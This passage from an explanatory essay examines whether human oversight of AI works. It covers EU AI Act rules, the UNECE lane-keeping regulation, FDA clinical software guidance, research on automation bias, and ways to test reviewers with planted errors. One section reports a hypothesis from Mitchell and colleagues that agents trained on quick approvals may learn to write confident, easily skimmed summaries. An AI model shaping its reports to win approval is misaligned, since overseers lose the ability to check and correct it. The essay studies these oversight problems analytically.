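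| Safety component of machinery | Equivalent requirements in the machinery rules by 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems on the market before the date set for them come under the Act's high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A private plant could therefore keep using an old gauge reader for years without an oversight duty under the Act, and the supplier would have a reason not to redesign it.

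The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A model that reads a gas network's gauges to decide when to relieve pressure would probably qualify, but it probably wouldn't if it read them for a monthly efficiency report. The amendments soften another duty as well, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient knowledge of AI, and now they must support that knowledge.

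### Two rules that take time into account

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a reviewer must be able to respond. The UN's rule on automated lane keeping does allow for response time. It covers cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. The current series of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) restricts these lane changes to roads where the system can handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

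When the car can no longer drive itself, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. It must also immediately suspend whatever the driver was watching on the built-in displays, as UNECE explains in an earlier amendment. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds after the demand before beginning a minimum risk manoeuvre to stop.

Ten seconds is enough time for many drivers who react slowly to take over, but at 130 km/h the car travels about 360 metres in that time. If its sensors first detect a stationary truck 200 metres ahead, the car can't give a ten-second warning. The regulation requires the car to brake by itself when a collision is imminent, so a manufacturer can't rely on the driver alone.

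In June 2026, the same UN forum adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles, which may have nobody on board to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require a safety case, a structured argument in which the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

Under US law, software that advises clinicians falls outside the medical device rules if it meets four criteria. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so needn't rely primarily on it. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from 29 January, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes the position that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion. Its reasons are that the clinician is unlikely to have time for a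 proper review and that urgency makes automation bias worse.

The FDA has held this position since at least 2022, although it then placed the time limit under a different criterion. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". An example in the guidance suggests what the term means. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from information such as smoking history and blood pressure, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

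Another criterion excludes all software that analyses medical images. Software can draft a summary with a recommended diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, and the FDA won't enforce the device rules as long as a clinician reviews and finalises the draft. Software that extracts the findings from the scan remains a device. The boundary falls almost exactly between perception and reasoning. That makes sense, because a clinician can check a diagnosis against written findings and a guideline, but can only check the findings by reading the scan again.

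The FDA's test for independent review is mostly about what developers disclose. They should describe the data, logic and validation results behind a recommendation, and may sometimes need to run usability tests, but they don't have to show that clinicians reject wrong recommendations. In the skin-disease and treatment experiments, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, so access to the reasons is poor evidence that a reviewer will catch errors.

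### Do reviewers have the ability that the rules assume?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks most oversight rules assume, without testing it, that people can do the oversight expected of them. He surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) and concluded that people generally can't. They follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Green therefore concluded that these policies can help an agency adopt a flawed algorithm it would otherwise struggle to defend, because it can point to a person with the final say. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

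The experiments on automation bias and false overrides support the first conclusion for many tasks but not all. The second is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected if no reviewer had been available. The FDA's policy at least shows that the mechanism exists outside government agencies' own decisions, because some software escapes the device rules on the grounds that a clinician is supposed to be able to check it. Police policies that treat a face match as only a lead may similarly make it easier to accept software that returns innocent lookalikes.

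Green discusses tasks in which the person's ability stays roughly constant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people's ability declines when they oversee AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". While pursuing a goal, a user also has to approve actions, follow the agent's plan and anticipate side effects, often faster than anyone can read. Companies tell users to double-check but give them few means of doing so. Users then start approving requests without much thought and lose practice in the task they are supposed to judge.

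Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later approvals even less careful.

This is a position paper with no new experiment, and the loop is a hypothesis. The evidence on lost skills is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies show. The argument probably applies more to reviewers who get little practice. Someone who compares a number with the dial in a photograph practises reading gauges all day, while someone who approves an inspection robot's fifty-step log may not look at a gauge for months.

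Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, so its user has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up, but this argument is weaker where a deployer can keep the same version for a year and train its reviewers on it.

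### What else a responsible person provides

Oversight can be worth having even if it catches few errors. *Better together* (2025), a review from KU Leuven in Belgium, identifies accountability as one purpose of oversight, meaning that an identifiable person answers for the decision. That also makes the decision easier to contest. Osorio could sue the detective who relied on the face match, and a court could ask what the detective had done to confirm it. Accountability helps after the harm and may deter other careless arrests, but it came too late to prevent Lipps from spending months in jail.

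Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety operator but not the company, although Uber had designed a system with no early alert and a delay before emergency braking. It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for a missed error only if they had enough time, information and authority to catch it.

People can oversee AI effectively in some settings. Green cites a study in which staff who screened reports of child neglect overruled many risk scores that a software fault had made wrong. They probably did well because they had other information about the families. The radiologists in the MASAI trial had a defined task and feedback. A legal duty of oversight is more likely to make a system safer if it secures conditions like these than if it only requires a person to be present.

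Green would require agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency adopts the algorithm. Green doesn't recommend removing people and leaving the algorithm in charge.

### Should deployers have to prove that their oversight works?

Regulators might not need a new law to ask for proof that oversight works, because Article 14 already requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". But the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies asked about human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

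Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a deployer's reviewers catch more than half of wrong outputs. If the test includes 30 wrong outputs, the reviewers must catch at least 20. A team that catches 70% on average would fail this test by chance about 27% of the time. If the test includes 60 wrong outputs, the reviewers must catch at least 37, and the same team would fail only about 6% of the time.

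If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases, finding 60 real errors takes about 12,000 outputs with known correct answers. Planting errors is much quicker, and even a fairly small deployer could do it. At a clinic that reads 50 scans a week, 60 planted errors over a year would make up about 2% of cases, a smaller share than at the European airport. The result would describe only the team's performance, since 60 errors are too few to judge each reviewer.

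To pass, the deployer should have to show a low rate of false overrides as well as an adequate catch rate. The plant reviewer who caught half of the wrong readings but changed 5% of the correct ones to wrong ones raised the number of errors from 60 to 77. This could happen even if the reviewer had training, authority and a stop button. If reviewers change none of 1,000 correct outputs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% for the rate of false overrides.

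The test also has to cover what happens after a reviewer spots the error. Baltimore County's security staff would have passed a test that ended when they cancelled the gun alert, and Waymo's remote agents might have passed a test held on an ordinary day. A regulator could ask a deployer to measure how long a correction takes to reach whoever is about to act, including when hundreds of requests arrive at once.

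Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to test reviewers, but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that a measure can lose its value once people work towards it. A manager who needs the team to pass has an incentive to plant obvious errors. An outside body could reduce both problems by choosing the errors from the system's real mistakes and receiving only results for the team as a whole. It would still have to audit ordinary cases, because reviewers may be more careful when they expect a test.

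A deployer whose reviewers fail should no longer be allowed to count them as a safeguard. It would have to show that the AI is accurate enough without them, add a different check, or restrict the system's use. A hospital or police force might still need a named person to make the decision and hear complaints, but it would have to justify the system's safety separately.

Reviewers can also easily catch planted errors in a test and still be unable to prevent harm that occurs within a second. For such uses, the lane-keeping rule is a better model than Article 14, because a regulator can test what the system does when nobody responds.
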